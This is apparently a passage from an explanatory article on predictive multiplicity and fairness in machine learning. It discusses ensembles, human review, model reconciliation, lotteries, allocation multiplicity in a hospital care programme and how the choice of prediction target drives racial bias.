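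Combining models can create a selection gap even when none of them has one. Suppose three models each accept one of three people in group A and one of three in group B, so none has a selection gap. If the models each accept a different person in A but the same person in B, a majority vote accepts nobody in A and one person in B, a gap of 33 percentage points. This cannot happen if a lender uses the average scores directly, but a developer who applies a cutoff has to measure the gap again.

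A system can abstain on doubtful cases and send them to a person. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) choose these cases by combining how clearly the average of several models favours one answer with how much each model's prediction varies when the input changes slightly. They distinguish audit risk, a wrong prediction that nobody reviews, from audit cost, a review of a prediction that was right.

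The method was tested on language models that classified text and tabular records. Checking several models instead of one substantially reduced the audit risk, to nearly zero for some datasets, but moderately increased the number of reviews. The method can still miss errors that all the models share, and it assumes that reviewers are always right.

The effect on group fairness depends on those reviewers, and Lee and colleagues cite examples of both improvement and harm. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to replace a recommended default with harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black. An organisation that adds human review therefore needs to measure disparity in the final decisions as well as in the predictions.

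**Reconciling models.** Developers can also edit the models until they agree. When two models clearly disagree about a set of people, at least one of them can be improved there. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses this fact to reconcile models. Its procedure finds the pairs that disagree most and uses held-out data to identify the less accurate model in each disputed region. It then moves that model's predictions towards the actual outcomes and the average of all the models' predictions, and keeps the change only if the error falls.

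This procedure reduced the rate of disagreement by 91% to 99.8% in tests with 25 models on each of four datasets. Accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6% relative to averaging the original models. The paper does not report any measure of group fairness, so we don't know how much the procedure harms fairness. The harm could be large, because the procedure does nothing to keep a low disparity between groups from growing. If a developer has deliberately raised one group's scores to close a gap, the procedure may treat the difference from the other models as an error and remove it.

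Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 systems. They base this on the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt, and describe it as a built-in appeal. The policy had higher balanced accuracy than averaging the scores, choosing one at random or using the highest. It also kept the fairness gain at tolerances of up to 3%. At the 1% tolerance, the largest gap between groups was 0.5 points in false positive rates and 5.9 points in false negative rates.

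However, the policy misses more people who reoffend. Its false negative rate was 31.1%, compared with 17.0% for the ordinary scoring systems, while its false positive rate was 27.8%, compared with 43.0%. Among the people released in 2019, it missed roughly 75 more reoffenders and wrongly rated 200 fewer people as likely to reoffend. The balance between the two errors also depends on the number of models, because adding one can lower a person's score but never raise it. Singh and Castillo recommend the approach for punitive decisions. A lender who accepted everyone whom any good model accepts would lose money on the extra defaults.

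Creel and Hellman recommend choosing one of several good models at random for each decision. This makes people less likely to be refused by every lender, although each individual decision is no less arbitrary. Suppose half of the good models would refuse Ana. If three lenders all use the same randomly chosen model, she has a 50% chance of three refusals. If each lender chooses its own model at random, the chance is 12.5%. Random choice does not help someone whom every model refuses.

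Haghighat and colleagues found that choosing a model at random for each person was about 1% to 4% less accurate than averaging. The effect on fairness depends on which models are included. In the earlier example of six models, replacing Q with an even lottery between Q and P would raise the expected gap from 3 to 6 points. A lender that wants to keep the gain has to find several fair models that disagree about individuals, not just the fairest one.

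## Does the Rashomon set contain the fairest decisions?

The Rashomon set does not necessarily contain the fairest decisions. When a hospital or employer has a limited number of places, many different selections of people can be equally useful, but near-optimal models may produce only a few of them. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the Rashomon set can lead to fairer outcomes only to the extent that its models produce the others.

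### Counting equally useful selections

An allocation is a choice of k people out of n to receive a place. Jain and colleagues treat each person as either qualified or unqualified, and measure an allocation's utility by the share of selected people who are qualified, so two allocations have equal utility if they select the same number of qualified people. Allocation multiplicity means that more than one allocation has the same utility.

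Suppose 10 people apply for 5 places and 6 of them are qualified. A model gives the places to 4 qualified people and 1 unqualified person. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b people from a, the number of selections with the same utility is:

C(6, 4) × C(4, 1) = 15 × 4 = 60

Two good models can produce at most two of these 60 selections. If 25 people are selected from 100, of whom 50 are qualified, about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible selections include exactly 21 qualified people and so have equal utility.

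A model with low loss does not always make a useful selection, because loss depends on everyone's score, while utility depends only on who ranks in the top k. A model that gives everyone a score near 0.5 has a high loss but may still rank the right people first. Also, developers measure loss on past cases, but utility depends on the current applicants.

### The healthcare study

Jain and colleagues tested their argument on the public version of the records from the hospital care programme described earlier. These semi-synthetic records are artificial but closely resemble those of the real patients. They ran 250 simulations, each with 1,000 patients competing for places. In the main setting, the programme had places for 25% of patients, and the 32% who would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year counted as qualified.

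They looked for good models in four ways. They built scoring systems from different sets of features, trained neural networks on different random samples, saved a network at successive stages of training while reshuffling the data, and adjusted a network's weights to raise particular patients' scores. They kept every model whose validation loss was within 0.01 of the best model found by the same method, and gave the places to the patients with the highest scores.

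| Source of selections | Good models | Distinct selections | Lowest illness ratio | Pairwise consistency | Qualified patients never selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different features | 1,674 | 502 | 1.12 | 95% | 10% |
| Different training samples | 997 | 997 | 1.12 | 97% | 16% |
| Reshuffled data | 959 | 75 | 1.19 | 99% | 29% |
| Adjusted weights | 999 | 54 | 1.18 | 99% | 27% |
| Equal-utility selections | – | – | 0.86 | 80% | none |

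The illness ratio is the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients divided by the average among selected White patients. The figure of 0.86 comes from a reference selection that takes the sickest patients first. Pairwise consistency is the chance that two selections picked at random give a patient the same result. Over several levels of scarcity, pairwise consistency was about 95% for the good models and 75% for all equal-utility selections.

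For comparison with the last column, a single selection in this setting gives about 219 of the 250 places to qualified patients, so it leaves out about 101 of the 320 who qualify, or 32%. The scoring systems gave most of those patients a place in at least one selection. The networks trained on reshuffled data barely reduced the share left out, since 29% of qualified patients never got a place from any of them.

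Averaging the models' scores did not solve the problem either. The averaged model selected older patients than a random equal-utility selection would.

### How much does the illness ratio prove?

The illness ratio is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. Jain and colleagues call it a threshold test, but *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) introduced that name for a method that estimates the cutoff each group faced. The illness ratio only compares averages, so it cannot estimate those cutoffs. Suppose a hospital accepts everyone with three or more illnesses. If half of the accepted Black patients have three illnesses and half have seven, their average is five. If half of the accepted White patients have three and half have five, their average is four. The ratio is 1.25, even though both groups faced the same cutoff.

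Gaebler and Goel (2024) offer a partial remedy in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. Here, their test would find discrimination against Black patients only if the hospital selected them less often and those it selected were sicker. They prove that this combination reliably indicates discrimination if, roughly, the two groups are similarly hard to assess. At the real hospital, Black patients were 12% of the sample but 19% of those enrolled, so the first condition fails and the test is inconclusive.

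Comparing patients with the same score gives better evidence. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, the original study of the hospital's commercial algorithm. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Jain and colleagues found a related bias in their own models, which predicted illness. Among equally sick patients, the good models consistently gave Black patients lower scores.

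The reference selection also makes the contrast look larger because it alternates between Black and White patients when they have the same number of illnesses. Black patients are a small minority in the data, so they get a large share of the tied places, which go to the least sick of those selected. This lowers the average for the selected Black patients and probably helps explain why the ratio falls below 1.

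The contrast also depends on how scarce places are. With places for only 10% of patients and the same definition of "qualified", the lowest ratios from the four methods ranged from 0.92 to 1.11, compared with 0.95 for the reference selection. With places for 50%, they ranged from 1.25 to 1.31, slightly above the reference selection's 1.21.

### Why good models miss so many selections

Jain and colleagues give three causes. One is limited sampling, because nobody can list every neural network with a near-optimal loss. The table supports this, since some methods found many more distinct selections than others.

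But better sampling may not help much, because even a complete search of near-optimal linear models found few alternatives. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) used linear models so that they could calculate each patient's best and worst possible rank across the whole Rashomon set without sampling. They then counted the selected patients who would lose their place under at least one near-optimal model. Every model fills the same number of places, so the count cannot rise merely because one model accepts more people. On a subset of the hospital data, the share of selected patients who could lose their place levelled off slightly above 2% for models that predicted cost and just above 1% for models that predicted illness.

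Another cause is that places always go to the patients with the highest scores. If there are 100 places, the patient ranked 100th gets one and the patient ranked 101st does not, even if their scores are almost identical. Jain and colleagues tried a lottery near the cutoff. In this example, the top 75 patients would get places outright, and the next 50 would enter a lottery, weighted by score, for the remaining 25. In the main setting, the lottery reduced the share of selected patients who were qualified from 87.6% to 86.9%. Pairwise consistency was 94%, compared with 95% for the scoring systems.

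A lottery open to all patients, with much better odds for those with high scores, had a larger effect. Consistency fell to 89% and the lowest illness ratio to 1.02. The share of qualified patients among the 250 selected fell to 85.1%, a drop of about six patients.

However, the 1.02 is the best result from many draws, and a hospital would draw only once. It could not pick the best draw in advance, because the ratio depends on illnesses recorded in the following year. The lowest ratios in the table overstate what a hospital could reliably achieve for the same reason.

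The third cause is that the features can lead every good model to give some qualified people low scores. The models in this study used age, sex, past spending on various kinds of care, and illnesses from the previous year. Someone who needed care but rarely received it can look healthy in these records. Training more models on the same features would not reveal the need, and a lottery weighted by the scores would still give that person poor odds.

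### Is the ideal selection a real option?

In the small example, nobody can deliberately choose one of the 60 selections without knowing who is qualified, and a decision maker who knew that would select five qualified people instead of four. Someone choosing five people at random would do at least as well as the model only 26% of the time, because 66 of the 252 possible selections contain four or more qualified people.

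The 80% consistency figure also assumes this knowledge. A lottery would produce that figure if it gave each qualified patient a 68% chance of a place and each unqualified patient a 5% chance. A hospital could run that lottery only if it knew which patients were qualified.

Equal-utility selections therefore mark a limit, like the one that Laufer and colleagues calculated from known outcomes.

Jain and colleagues reply that most decision makers ultimately care about realised utility, not expected utility. Knowing that other selections would have worked as well should encourage decision makers to collect better information, and they can use past cases with known outcomes to see how far their models fall short. This is a good reason to look for better data, but it doesn't show that the hospital rejected a fairer selection it could have identified at the time.

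Their definition of utility also makes the set of alternatives larger than many hospitals would accept. Under that definition, a patient with two illnesses and a patient with eight are equally good choices. A hospital that wanted to reach the sickest patients would prefer a selection full of patients with eight illnesses to one full of patients with two.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) makes a separate moral argument for lotteries. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have claims to a good, for example because they need it. If there isn't enough for everyone, giving each person with a claim a chance respects those who end up with nothing. On this view, a qualified patient whom every good model rejects has been treated unfairly even if the models are as accurate as possible.

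Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that fairness requires a lottery when some claims are stronger than others. Perhaps the places should go to the people with the strongest claims. Even if Broome is right that people's chances should match the strength of their claims, an equal lottery can be further from that ideal than a fixed choice. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first candidate the job outright is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

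They also point out that when the number of places is fixed, the same number of people miss out no matter which models the organisations use. More varied models change only who misses out. This weakens the complaint about patients who are never selected, but the point applies less to lending, where the number of loans can vary.

### The target, the features and the data

A disparity range covers only models that predict the same outcome from the same features and learn from the same records. In the hospital case, much of the bias came from predicting costs instead of illness. Black and White patients with the same score from the commercial algorithm went on to have similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of barriers to getting care. An accurate prediction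 of cost therefore understated how sick Black patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
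| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An auditor who ran FaiRS with cost as the outcome would probably not find the illness model. The illness model's top group accounts for about a quarter less of total costs than the cost model's, so the illness model is unlikely to meet a strict bound on cost prediction error. The auditor might then report that little improvement was possible, even though changing the target from cost to illness would almost double the share of Black patients in the top group.

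Doctors corrected little of the bias. They could decide whether to enrol patients who scored above the 55th percentile but below the cutoff for automatic enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted illnesses at each score level.

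The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data from 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost. With the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients at the same risk scores. With the new target, the difference fell by 84%, to 7,758.

An auditor can also calculate a range across targets. Watson-Daniels and colleagues combine the scores from several models, each predicting a different outcome, and find the weights that put the fewest or the most members of a group in the top k. On the hospital data, a mix of 95% illness and 5% total cost gave a high share of Black patients while still capturing much of each outcome. Changing the weights could alter the decision for nearly 5% of patients, compared with 1% to 2% for near-optimal models of a single target. The comparison is approximate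 because the two figures use slightly different definitions. No single loss limits this kind of range, so the auditor has to justify each target by the purpose of the programme.

Illness is a better target than cost here, but still imperfect. The programme exists to help patients, and the sickest are not always those who would benefit most. A count of recorded illnesses also misses undiagnosed conditions. The public data include laboratory results, which Jain and colleagues did not use as features. Adding them might help a model identify sick patients who have received little care, but only if those patients had been tested. Everyone in the original study had insurance, so no model trained on these records could learn about the needs of uninsured people.

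Laufer and colleagues hold the target and dataset fixed for clarity, but note that a plaintiff can challenge either separately. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* adds that finding a fairer model of equal accuracy should not excuse an algorithm that nobody should be using. It suggests that in many cases the most effective alternative may not be an algorithm.
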